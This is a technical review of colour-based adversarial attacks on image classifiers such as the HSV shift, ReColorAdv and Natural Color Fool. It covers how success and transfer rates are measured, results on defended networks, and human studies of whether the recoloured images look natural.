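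The share of labels that an attack changes gives only a range for accuracy under attack. Suppose the label changes on a share c of all images. An image that stays right keeps its label, so accuracy under attack, r, can't exceed 1 − c. At most a share c of the images can go from right to wrong, so r can't be less than a − c, where a is the starting accuracy. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the HSV-shift attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a starting accuracy of 94.4%, and it changed 86.3% of the labels. Accuracy under attack was therefore between 8.1% and 13.7%, and success on initially correct images was between 85.5% and 91.4%. This success rate is a little below the original result on VGG16.

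#### When the attack corrects mistakes

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* reports both label changes and accuracy for the HSV-shift attack on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, and comparing them shows that the fall in accuracy understates how many correct labels the attack made wrong. The attack changed ResNet-50's label on 89.0% of the images and lowered its accuracy from 72.6% to 15.6%. Only 11.0% of the images kept their label, so at most 11.0% were classified correctly both before and after the attack. At least 4.6 points of the remaining accuracy must therefore come from images that ResNet-50 first got wrong and that the attack moved to the correct label.

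This happens because the search stops at any change of label. The effect is clearest for AlexNet, whose accuracy under attack is 5.7% even though its label changed on 99.4% of the images, so it resisted the attack on at most 0.6% of them. For ResNet-50, the success rate on initially correct images is 78.5% when calculated from the printed accuracies, but the true rate is at least 84.8%. Attacking only initially correct images avoids the problem.

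### How wrong the new label is

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 130 dog breeds, and confusing two terrier breeds is a smaller error than labelling a terrier as a truck. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* sorts the classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles. The HSV-shift attack changed 89.0% of ResNet-50's labels but moved only 40.6% of the images into a different group. Of 390 dog photographs, the network labelled 319 as a different breed after the attack. The correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 76.0% of the attacked images, compared with 90.6% of the originals.

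These figures help show what an attack would do in practice. For example, a filter that separates private scenes from public ones may still work after many labels change, as long as the new labels stay in the same broad group. Testers can report the share of images that leave their broad group alongside the ordinary success rate without extra work.

An attack can change an image's label without causing an error. If a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor, the label can switch from one to the other and still be correct. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such cases by using only photographs that contain a single ImageNet object.

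### What a result has to state

A reader needs the following details to repeat a measurement or compare it with another:

- **Starting accuracy**, measured on the same images as the attack.
- **Images**: the dataset, the number of images, their size and how the tester chose them.
- **Search**: the number of trials or steps, the number of restarts, and whether the search stops at the first mistake.
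- **Limits**: the colour space, the displacement bound in stated units and any smoothness penalty.
- **Access**: whether the attacker used gradients, confidence scores or only labels from the tested model. For a transfer attack, the result should also name the model on which the attacker made the images.
- **Code**: the original program or a new version.
- **File format** of the attacked images.

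A reimplemented attack can differ from the original in ways that affect the result. Shamsabadi and colleagues reimplemented the HSV-shift attack and describe its hue and saturation shifts as random numbers between 0 and 1. If their code follows that description, it can only raise saturation, whereas the original attack can also lower it.

The file format can substantially affect an attack's measured success rate. When *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* compressed the HSV-shift images as JPEGs, the success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 89.0% to 73.7% at the highest quality setting and to 66.2% at a quality of 50. This is probably because the search stops at the first change of label, leaving many images so close to the decision boundary that a tiny further change pushes them back across it. The paper's own attack, FilterFool, kept a success rate of at least 96% at the highest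 quality. A tester should therefore save attacked images in a lossless format such as PNG, reload them and classify the saved files.

Sample size limits precision. With 1,000 images and a rate near 40%, chance alone can move the result by about three percentage points either way.

### ImageNet results with direct access

Yuan and colleagues compared their own attack, Natural Color Fool (NCF), with the HSV-shift attack, ReColorAdv and ACE. They ran those three attacks with default settings on the same 1,000 competition images that Zhao and colleagues had used for ACE. Their tables list the HSV-shift attack as SAE. Other papers call it SemAdv or SemanticAdv, a name it shares with an unrelated method that edits attributes of faces.

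The table shows the share of all images misclassified, including those the network got wrong before the attack. The attacker had direct access to the tested network. The last three rows come from *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, which used three validation images from each ImageNet class.

| Images | Network | Original images | HSV shift | ReColorAdv | ACE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
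| 1,000 competition images | ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| 1,000 competition images | VGG-19 | 11.4% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 competition images | MobileNet-v2 | 12.8% | 92.2% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| 1,000 competition images | Inception-v3 | 19.2% | 78.2% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 83.8% |
| 3,000 validation images | ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 84.4% | – | – | – |
| 3,000 validation images | ResNet-18 | 35.0% | 88.3% | – | – | – |
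| 3,000 validation images | AlexNet | 48.3% | 94.3% | – | – | – |

The last three HSV figures are each about five points too low because of the corrected mistakes. Shamsabadi and colleagues report almost identical rates of changed labels, but they belong to the same research group and used the same 3,000 images, so their figures are not independent confirmation.

ReColorAdv and ACE reduce the accuracy of each of these undefended networks to less than 5%. Huang and colleagues found a similar result for ACE on ResNet-50. Accuracies this low leave too little room to tell which of the two attacks is stronger. The HSV-shift attack does slightly worse, most clearly on Inception-v3, where its success rate on initially correct images is 73.0%. It may also change colours far more drastically than ReColorAdv, so the two attacks' changes may not be equally visible.

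### Transfer to networks the attacker has not seen

The order changes when the attacker makes the images on one network and tests them on another. The next table gives error rates from the same experiment by Yuan and colleagues. ViT-S, XCiT-N12 and DeiT-S are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The other networks are convolutional.

| Made on | Tested on | Original images | HSV shift | ReColorAdv | ACE | NCF |
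|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | 11.4% | 46.9% | 39.9% | 26.0% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 37.0% | 38.1% | 18.3% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ViT-S | 13.3% | 44.5% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-18 | XCiT-N12 | 13.7% | 37.4% | 36.7% | 22.4% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-18 | DeiT-S | 5.8% | 22.2% | 17.3% | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | 11.4% | 45.8% | 19.9% | 24.1% | 57.7% |
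| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 36.5% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 47.7% |
| Inception-v3 | ViT-S | 13.3% | 46.6% | 16.3% | 19.4% | 45.3% |
| Inception-v3 | XCiT-N12 | 13.7% | 34.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | 5.8% | 23.4% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 23.8% |

The HSV-shift attack is the weakest of the three older methods when the attacker has direct access to the target network, but its images usually transfer best to other networks. The transfer rate hardly depends on which network the attacker used to make the images. ResNet-50 misclassifies 37.0% of those made on ResNet-18 and 36.5% of those made on Inception-v3. For ReColorAdv, switching from ResNet-18 to Inception-v3 lowers the rate from 38.1% to 15.9%. A large hue shift disturbs most networks in a similar way, while ReColorAdv's small adjustments are tailored to details of the network used to make them. ReColorAdv's images also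 tend to lie near that network's decision boundary.

A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a network is robust. VGG-19 misclassifies 19.9% of the ReColorAdv images made to attack Inception-v3, but 96.0% of those made to attack VGG-19 itself.

Adversarial images can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In the 3,000-image test in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, HSV-shift images made on ResNet-50 changed AlexNet's label 77.0% of the time, while images made on AlexNet changed ResNet-50's label only 35.9% of the time. AlexNet is easier to fool, so attacks on it probably stop after fewer trials, at shifts that don't change a stronger network's label.

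#### Subtracting the initial errors

Raw error rates exaggerate how well an attack transfers, because they include mistakes the model already makes on the original images. DeiT-S misclassifies 9.1% of the ACE images made on ResNet-18, but it misclassifies 5.8% of the originals, so the attack added 3.3 points. Dividing this increase by the initial accuracy of 94.2% gives a success rate of 3.5% on images that DeiT-S initially classified correctly. This conversion assumes that the attack rarely turns a wrong prediction into a correct one, which is less certain for transfer than for a direct attack.

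The same conversion brings two sets of ACE results closer together. Zhao and colleagues reported that 14.9% of the images made on Inception-v3 fooled VGG-19, while Yuan and colleagues reported 24.1%. Zhao and colleagues had left out images on which the two networks already disagreed. Removing the initial errors from Yuan and colleagues' figure lowers it to 14.3%. The two papers share six transfer pairs among Inception-v3, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and after conversion their rates agree to within one percentage point for four of them. The largest remaining gap is for images made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, where the rates are 16.4% and 8.6%.

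Tests of defences need the same correction. Converting images to greyscale before VGG-19 classifies them lowers its error on HSV-shift images made on Inception-v3 from 45.8% to 33.6%. But the conversion also raises the error on original images from 11.4% to 26.7%, so most of the remaining errors would occur without any attack. With the conversion, the attack fools only 9.4% of the images that VGG-19 classifies correctly without it, down from 38.8%. An attacker who adapts to the conversion would do better, as the greyscale tests of ReColorAdv showed.

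#### Why NCF leads its own comparison

Researchers usually publish such comparisons to introduce a new attack, and the test conditions can favour that attack even when nobody intends them to. NCF outperforms the other attacks in almost every transfer test in the table. It uses a library of real photographs to choose plausible colours for the kinds of object in the picture, then shifts the image's overall colours towards them. Its printed formula applies the same 3 × 3 matrix and three offsets to every pixel, whichever object the pixel belongs to. By that formula, NCF is a global colour attack with twelve parameters, the channel-mixing affine rule applied in Lab.

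NCF searches more extensively than the HSV-shift attack. It tries 50 sets of target colours, adjusts the matrix for the best set with 15 gradient steps, and repeats the whole process ten times. It then keeps the result that most strongly favours a wrong class, whereas the HSV-shift attack stops at the first shift that changes the label, however narrowly.

Yuan and colleagues also tested NCF without the gradient steps and the repetitions. The error rate it caused on Inception-v3 fell from 83.8% to 51.6%, and transfer to VGG-19 fell from 57.7% to 42.2%. Both reduced figures are below the HSV-shift attack's 78.2% and 45.8%. Much of NCF's advantage therefore comes from the search rather than the natural colours. A fairer transfer test would run all 1,000 trials of the HSV-shift attack and keep the shift with the highest-scoring wrong answer. This requires the network's scores as well as its labels.

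### Why the HSV shift fails on one defended network

Results differ most for networks trained to resist additive attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran lowered the accuracy of such a network on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 8.4%, a success rate of 90.4%. Shamsabadi and colleagues found something similar with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, where the HSV-shift attack changed 86.7% of the ordinary network's labels and 96.6% of the labels from a version with adversarial training and a modified loss.

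Fazlija and colleagues ran the same attack in a study that was mainly about whether people notice altered images. The attack succeeded on only 14.2% of 2,966 ImageNet photographs. They tested it on a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per channel. Fazlija's team chose this network because it was the most robust ResNet-50 at that limit in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks.

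The number of trials can't explain the difference, since both studies allowed 1,000 per image.

Image size is an unlikely cause, because the attack recolours each pixel without regard to its neighbours or to the number of pixels. When Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it on ordinary ResNet-50 networks, it changed 88.9% of the labels on ImageNet and 86.3% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's closely related classes should, if anything, make labels easier to change.

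Adversarial training might protect better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because the photographs and classes differ, but other results suggest that this difference can't account for a rate as low as 14.2%.

| Adversarially trained ImageNet network | Attack | Success on initially correct images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 tested by Hsiung and colleagues | Hue only, ten gradient steps | 38.9% |
| ResNet-152, standard layers | HSV-shift images made on Inception-v3 | 37.3% |
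| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | HSV-shift images made on Inception-v3 | 38.5% |
| ResNeXt with denoising layers | HSV-shift images made on Inception-v3 | 37.8% |

The last three rows are converted from error rates that Yuan and colleagues report. All four attacks were handicapped, because the hue attack couldn't change saturation and took only ten steps, and the images for the other three attacks were made to fool a different network. On CIFAR-10, the same hue attack fooled Hsiung and colleagues' additively trained network on 18.6% of the images it had initially classified correctly, far below the 90.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran achieved with 1,000 trials on a similar network. A full HSV-shift search on ordinary ImageNet photographs would therefore probably give a figure well above 39%.

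That leaves the choice of images as the leading explanation. Fazlija and colleagues selected validation images that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence, that contained a single object and that showed no obvious editing. With such high confidence, a colour shift has to overcome a large initial lead for the correct class. The single-object rule excludes images on which the attack could succeed easily by replacing one valid label with another. These choices suit a study of how altered images look, but they make 14.2% a poor estimate of the attack's success on a typical photograph.

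The evidence doesn't isolate this cause, because the networks in the table differ from the one in the study, and the programs may differ too. Fazlija and colleagues describe the successful HSV-shift images as having subtle, greyish colours. Greyish images would be likely if the network withstood most hues and failed only once the colour had almost gone. A program that drew hue shifts from too narrow a range could also produce subtle images. The images are public, so anyone can compare them with the originals and recover the shifts.

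A direct test would take little compute: run the same program against the same network on a random sample of correctly classified images, and report the success rate at each level of confidence. If the rate is close to 14% for the most confident images and much higher for the rest, selection explains the gap. If it is low at every level, the cause is the network or the program.

The defended network that resisted the HSV-shift attack was not robust to recolouring. NCF succeeded on 92.2% of the same photographs, leaving 7.8% accuracy, whereas a defender who tested only with the HSV shift would report 85.8%. The two attacks had been almost equally effective on ordinary networks, so a ranking of attacks on undefended networks doesn't hold for defended ones. NCF can also change the value coordinate, which the HSV shift holds fixed, and it searches with gradients. Either advantage may explain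 its higher success rate here.

### Newer kinds of classifier

The transfer results give no sign that vision transformers are immune to recolouring. HSV-shift images made to fool ResNet-18 also fooled ViT-S on 36.0% of the images it first got right, close to the 40.1% for VGG-19. The rate for DeiT-S was much lower, at 17.4%. DeiT-S has essentially the same design as ViT-S but was trained differently, so training seems to matter more here than the type of network. A direct attack on a transformer would probably succeed more often, so these transfer figures should be read as lower limits.

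The three transformers date from about 2021, and the 2025 study still used a ResNet-50. None of the figures above comes from a CLIP-type model, which learns from captioned images and can sort pictures into classes named in words. Such models learn from much larger and more varied collections of images, which might make them less sensitive to unusual colours. Their captions also mention colours, which might make them more sensitive, and we can't tell from results on ResNets which is true.

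A tester can measure a newer model with the existing attacks. The HSV-shift attack needs only the predicted label, so it works on any classifier, including a CLIP-type model with a fixed list of class names. Using the 1,000 competition images would make the result comparable with the tables above. For ReColorAdv, Laidlaw's published ImageNet-100 settings provide a common reference, but the tester should also report a longer run. The tester should attack the new model directly, because images made to fool an old network may not fool the new one, even if it is easy to fool with a direct attack.

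## Checking the images with people

Accuracy figures measure a classifier's mistakes, not whether people would notice the recolouring or still recognise the object. Hosseini and Poovendran call their HSV-shift images natural-looking, Laidlaw and Feizi call ReColorAdv's changes imperceptible, and Zhao and colleagues require only that images be unsuspicious. Laidlaw and Feizi's complaint about green skies and purple grass isn't specific to the HSV shift, because it covers three earlier papers, including the work on photographic negatives.

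Each claim needs its own experiment. To find out whether altered images look natural or unsuspicious, a tester can mix them with unaltered ones and ask people which are which. To find out whether the change is imperceptible, the tester has to show people the original as well. Hosseini and Poovendran also require people to see the same object as before, which a tester can check only by asking them what the picture shows. Neither they nor Laidlaw and Feizi asked people any of these questions in the papers that introduced their attacks.

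### How the SCOOTER study works

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on people, beginning with the HSV shift. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and ran a separate experiment for each attack. Every participant went through the same steps:

1. **Colour vision.** The participant looks for digits in five patterns of coloured dots. One mistake leads to exclusion. One pattern contains no digit, and many people failed because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so this step also catches inattention.
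2. **Comprehension.** The participant sees six pairs of images and picks the altered one in each. At least five answers must be right.
3. **Rating.** The participant rates 106 images one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are unaltered photographs, 50 are attacked images and six are attention checks.
4. **Attention.** Three of the checks are heavily corrupted images, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two of the six leads to exclusion.

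The program draws the images at random for each person, and nobody sees an original beside its altered version. The study therefore tests whether the images look suspicious, not whether people can tell them from the originals. Of the 128 people invited to rate the HSV-shift images, 74 gave valid ratings. The colour-vision check excluded 17, the comprehension check 16 and the attention checks 5, and the other 16 dropped out or had technical problems.

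This test is stricter than everyday viewing. The recruitment notice included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and half of the rated photographs had been attacked. The instructions were to mark filtered, unnaturally coloured and even greyscale pictures as modified, so an ordinary black-and-white portrait would count as modified although nobody would suspect an attack. A low rating means that people looking for alterations can find them, but a casual viewer might not.

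### Why finding no difference is not enough

A conventional significance test measures how surprising the results would be if attacked and real images had the same average rating. A p-value above 0.05 means the study has not demonstrated a difference, which can easily happen when the study is too small. Suppose a handful of raters score real images 0.8 points higher on average than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.5. The result isn't significant, but the true gap could easily be more than one point, so the study doesn't show that people see no difference.

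In an equivalence test, the attacker must show that attacked and real images get similar ratings. The tester first chooses a margin, which is 0.2 rating points in SCOOTER. The data must then rule out a gap larger than 0.2 points in either direction. At the 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. A gap of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18, so it passes. The same gap would be significant in a conventional test, because it is probably not zero, but it is small enough to count as equivalent.

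Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on how much ratings vary between groups of people. For each of the first three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. The average rating of real images varied most in the HSV-shift experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the middle. The margin of 0.2 therefore reflects normal variation between groups, not a judgement about how visible a change may be. Testers with a particular use in mind can choose another margin if they fix it before seeing the ratings.

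### The ratings

The first three attacks in the table change colours. The other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to alter or redraw the picture. The gap is the average rating of real images minus the average rating of attacked images.

| Attack | Raters | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV shift | 74 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
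| Natural Color Fool (NCF) | 61 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A small study can fail this test even when people can't see a difference, but the gaps here are large enough that a test for a gap above 0.2 would succeed for every attack. The HSV-shift images average close to "probably modified", with a gap about ten times the margin, so the claim that they look natural does not hold up in this experiment.

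The HSV shift still did better than both newer colour attacks, cAdv and NCF. Fazlija and colleagues found that the HSV-shift images tended to look slightly grey, whereas cAdv, which uses a neural network to recolour parts of the image, left distinctive patches of colour. They also found that NCF often spread strong colour across the whole picture, even though it takes its colours from real photographs.

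The comparison favours the HSV shift in one respect, because participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier. The HSV shift succeeded on 14.2% of the photographs and NCF on 92.2%. The HSV shift's rating therefore comes from about 420 relatively easy cases, while NCF's includes many photographs on which the HSV shift failed. A fairer ranking would use only photographs on which every attack succeeded.

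The ratings also depend on which other images people see. Real photographs averaged between 0.9 and 1.03 in four experiments, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP images and 0.72 alongside ACA images. In those two experiments, participants took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When alterations are harder to spot, people seem to become less sure of the real pictures too. It is therefore better to compare attacks by the gap between the ratings of real and attacked images than by the rating of attacked images alone. ACA has a slightly smaller gap than the HSV shift, although its images have a lower average rating.

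### The effect of attacking a defended network

All the images were made to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against additive attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the model's robustness may have forced the attacks to make larger changes, which would explain why their cAdv and NCF images look more altered than those in the original papers. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the original papers may have shown their best examples.

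For the HSV shift, attacking a defended network could produce images that look better or worse, because the search allows larger changes in saturation as it goes on. An ordinary network often fails in the first few trials, when the colours are still vivid but may be completely wrong. A network that takes more trials to fool is more likely to fail after the search has removed much of the colour. If people find a greyish street less odd than a green sky, images made to fool an ordinary network would score below −1.063.

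Fazlija and colleagues tested the attacked images on four ordinary networks to see whether their choice of network mattered. For the HSV-shift images, the number of networks an image fooled was almost unrelated to how realistic people found it, with a rank correlation of 0.06. They take the near-zero correlations across all six attacks as a sign that the results aren't specific to one network.

This is weak evidence for the HSV shift, because 92.4% of its images fooled none of the four ordinary networks. An attacker who targeted an ordinary network would produce a very different set of images. To check this directly, researchers could attack a defended and an ordinary network using the same photographs, then mix both sets of images in one rating study.

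### Replacing the raters with software

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can process images, rate each picture separately under nearly the same instructions. It put the colour attacks in the same order as people did, with averages of −0.91 for the HSV shift, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for NCF. It gave negative ratings to 89.1% of the HSV-shift images and 88.7% of DiffAttack's, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's.

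Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 ($293) for one study with people. Such a model is therefore a cheap first check. If it flags most of an attack's images, the attack is unlikely to pass a study with people, but images it accepts still need human raters. The SCOOTER ratings are public, so a tester can measure how closely a newer model's ratings match people's before relying on it.

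Image-quality formulas did worse. Fréchet distance compares two collections of images using features that a neural network computes, and a lower value means the collections are more alike. NCF had the best score, 147, and the HSV shift had a far worse one, 1,329, although people preferred the HSV-shift images.

Sample size may explain part of this disagreement. Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small samples, and NCF produced more than 2,700 successful images, compared with about 420 for the HSV shift. AdvPP produced the fewest, about 240, and has the worst distance even though people rated its images best. Recomputing the distance with the same number of images from each attack would show how much of the disagreement is not due to sample size.

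Fazlija and colleagues also tried 15 measures, including LPIPS, that compare each altered image with its original. They correlated the scores with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best overall, with correlations of 0.459 for the HSV shift, 0.127 for NCF and −0.057 for cAdv. TOPIQ can help a tester decide which HSV-shift images to inspect first, but it can't establish that one colour attack looks more natural than another.

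### Which image would people share?

SCOOTER did not include ReColorAdv, but Zhao and colleagues tested it, along with cAdv and ColorFool, in their user study of AdvCF, their colour-curve attack. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw an original photograph with two attacked versions below it, and was asked to imagine posting one on a site such as Facebook and say which was more acceptable to share.

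The study used 222 photographs for which all four attacks had produced an image that fooled at least one network other than the one used to make it. Zhao and colleagues included control questions in which the two attacked versions were identical, and kept the ten most reliable workers for each photograph, which left 262 of the 346 workers. The table shows how often workers chose the more popular attack in each of the six pairs, starting with the most one-sided.

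| More popular attack | Less popular attack | Share of choices for the more popular one |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | ColorFool | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | ColorFool | 69.7% |
| cAdv | AdvCF | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | AdvCF | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | ColorFool | 60.1% |
| cAdv | ReColorAdv | 55.7% |

Workers preferred ReColorAdv to AdvCF about two times in three, and cAdv did slightly better. Yet cAdv received one of the lowest ratings in SCOOTER. These results are compatible because an image can be the better of two altered versions and still look obviously altered. The two sets of cAdv images also came from different settings and target networks.

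Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks until their images were about equally likely to fool networks that hadn't been used to make them. This makes the comparison fairer than one with default settings, where a weak attack can do better simply because it changes the image less. To match the rates, they raised ReColorAdv's displacement bound in CIELUV to 0.18, three times the value that Laidlaw and Feizi use. If the bound applied equally to all three scaled coordinates, it allowed changes of 18 units in lightness and 36 in each colour coordinate. The images that Laidlaw and Feizi call imperceptible would presumably have done better, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test them.

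Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's good result to tighter limits on colour than on lightness. That explanation is doubtful, because equal bounds would have had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues also say ReColorAdv's images look like faded pictures, and people may find faded colours more acceptable than unnatural ones. AdvCF did well against cAdv when its colours happened to suit the objects, and badly when they didn't.

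The study also does not test Zhao and colleagues' own standard, because the workers always saw the original and had to choose one of the altered versions. The 67.1% preference ranks the two attacks but does not show that either would pass as an ordinary photograph.

### When colour decides the right answer

Neither study asked people to name the object. Fazlija and colleagues include an unchanged label in their definition of an adversarial example, but their experiment measures only how real an image looks. The two properties are independent. A violet frog looks altered but is still a frog. Recolouring a red tomato green can produce an image that looks natural but changes the correct label from "ripe" to "unripe".

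Hosseini and Poovendran assume that changing an image's colours preserves its label because people have a shape bias. They first describe this bias as a tendency to give more weight to shape than to properties such as size or texture when naming new items, and later as a preference for shape over colour, citing the same source. But naming unfamiliar objects by shape doesn't imply that colour is irrelevant to familiar categories. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles that come in many colours, but less so for ImageNet, which includes Granny Smith apples, red wine and the indigo bunting, a blue bird.

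Signal lights are the clearest case of a colour change that can alter the correct answer. A hue shift of 1/3 turns a red lamp, (1, 0, 0), into a green one, (0, 1, 0). A classifier that only has to find traffic lights should give the same answer for both. If the picture shows only the lamp, a classifier that reads the signal should answer "green" for the new image, and that answer should not be counted as an error. If the picture shows the whole signal, people may be able to tell from the lit lamp's position that it was originally red.

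The rest of the scene can give similar clues, because a global attack recolours it too. People who see a green tomato among blue leaves may work out that someone has shifted the colours and that the tomato was red. The tester therefore has to decide whether the correct label describes the object as it appears in the altered image or as it looked when photographed, and word the question accordingly.

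A tight bound on the colour change reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At its usual setting, ReColorAdv can change each RGB channel by at most 0.1, which is too little to turn a red lamp green but enough to turn the yellow of a ripe banana, (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), into a yellowish green, (0.8, 0.9, 0.2). People would still recognise the banana, but they might grade its ripeness differently.

To check the labels, the tester can give people the list of classes and ask them to classify both original and attacked images. The earlier test with negative traffic signs did this, and people's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Testing people on greyscale images doesn't show whether they can recognise the attacked ones. They may recognise a grey lemon from its shape and texture, but be misled by the colour of a green one and call it a lime.

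Researchers can use the results to correct the attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier gets 900 images right and an attack changes its answer on 400 of them, a success rate of 44.4%. If people give a new label to 10% of a random sample of those 400, about 40 of the successes are not clear errors. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the rate to 360/900, or 40%. The attacker may search again for a colour change that fools the classifier without changing the label people give.

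### A protocol for testing the images

The tester should first decide which claim the images have to support, since this determines the question and whether people see the original.

| Claim | Question to raters | Show the original? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is unchanged | Which of these classes does the picture show? | No | Answers on unaltered images |
| The image is unsuspicious | How likely is it that someone has modified this picture? | No | Ratings of unaltered images |
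| The change is imperceptible | Are these two pictures identical? | Yes, side by side | Answers on pairs that really are identical |
| One attack looks better than another | Which version is more acceptable for this use? | Optional | A 50% split |

Fifty people who give valid ratings are enough to expose an attack as visible as the HSV shift. In the three colour experiments by Fazlija and colleagues, about 60% of the people invited gave valid ratings, so a tester who needs 50 should invite about 85. Raters should use desktop or laptop screens at full brightness, with any blue-light filter off.

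Showing equivalence may take many more people. With a margin of 0.2, the standard error of the gap must be below about 0.12, or the test will fail even if the measured gap is exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no true gap, the standard error must be about 0.07.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend 50 raters because average ratings hardly varied between their simulated groups. Newly recruited groups would vary more, because the simulated groups were drawn from only 61 to 74 people, and any two groups of 50 from the same 61 share at least 39 members.

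The number of different images also matters. In a seventh SCOOTER study, 50 people rated images from an attack designed to transfer between networks, but the attack had produced only 108 successful images. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large for the study to have demonstrated equivalence, whatever the measured gap. A tester should estimate the standard error from a pilot study and then increase the number of both raters and images. Halving the standard error takes roughly four times as many of each.

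**Images to exclude.** The tester should remove unsuitable photographs before running the attack, so that the results can't influence which ones are removed. For a realism test, these include pictures with watermarks, coloured borders or existing filters, since people may correctly say that the originals were modified even before the attack. Fazlija and colleagues had to crop, replace or drop images in 553 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for such reasons. They also found tinted and watermarked pictures in the set of competition images that many attack papers use.

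Photographs with several labelled objects and classes that the label test shows to depend on colour should also be excluded. A colour-dependent class can stay if the attack's limits are tight enough to preserve its label. Selecting the photographs that are easiest for the classifier, as SCOOTER did, would make the images unrepresentative of the attack's usual output.

Real and attacked images should come from the same photographs, and each person should see only one version of each photograph. In SCOOTER, the real images came from the full collection, but the attacked ones came only from photographs on which the attack had succeeded, so differences between the photographs may have affected the gap between real and attacked images.

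A third group of images, with popular photo filters or mild white-balance errors, would make the ratings easier to interpret, because people looking for alterations will mark many of these as modified too. If the attacked images score as well as the filtered ones, within a margin chosen beforehand, they are no more suspicious than the edited photographs people see every day.
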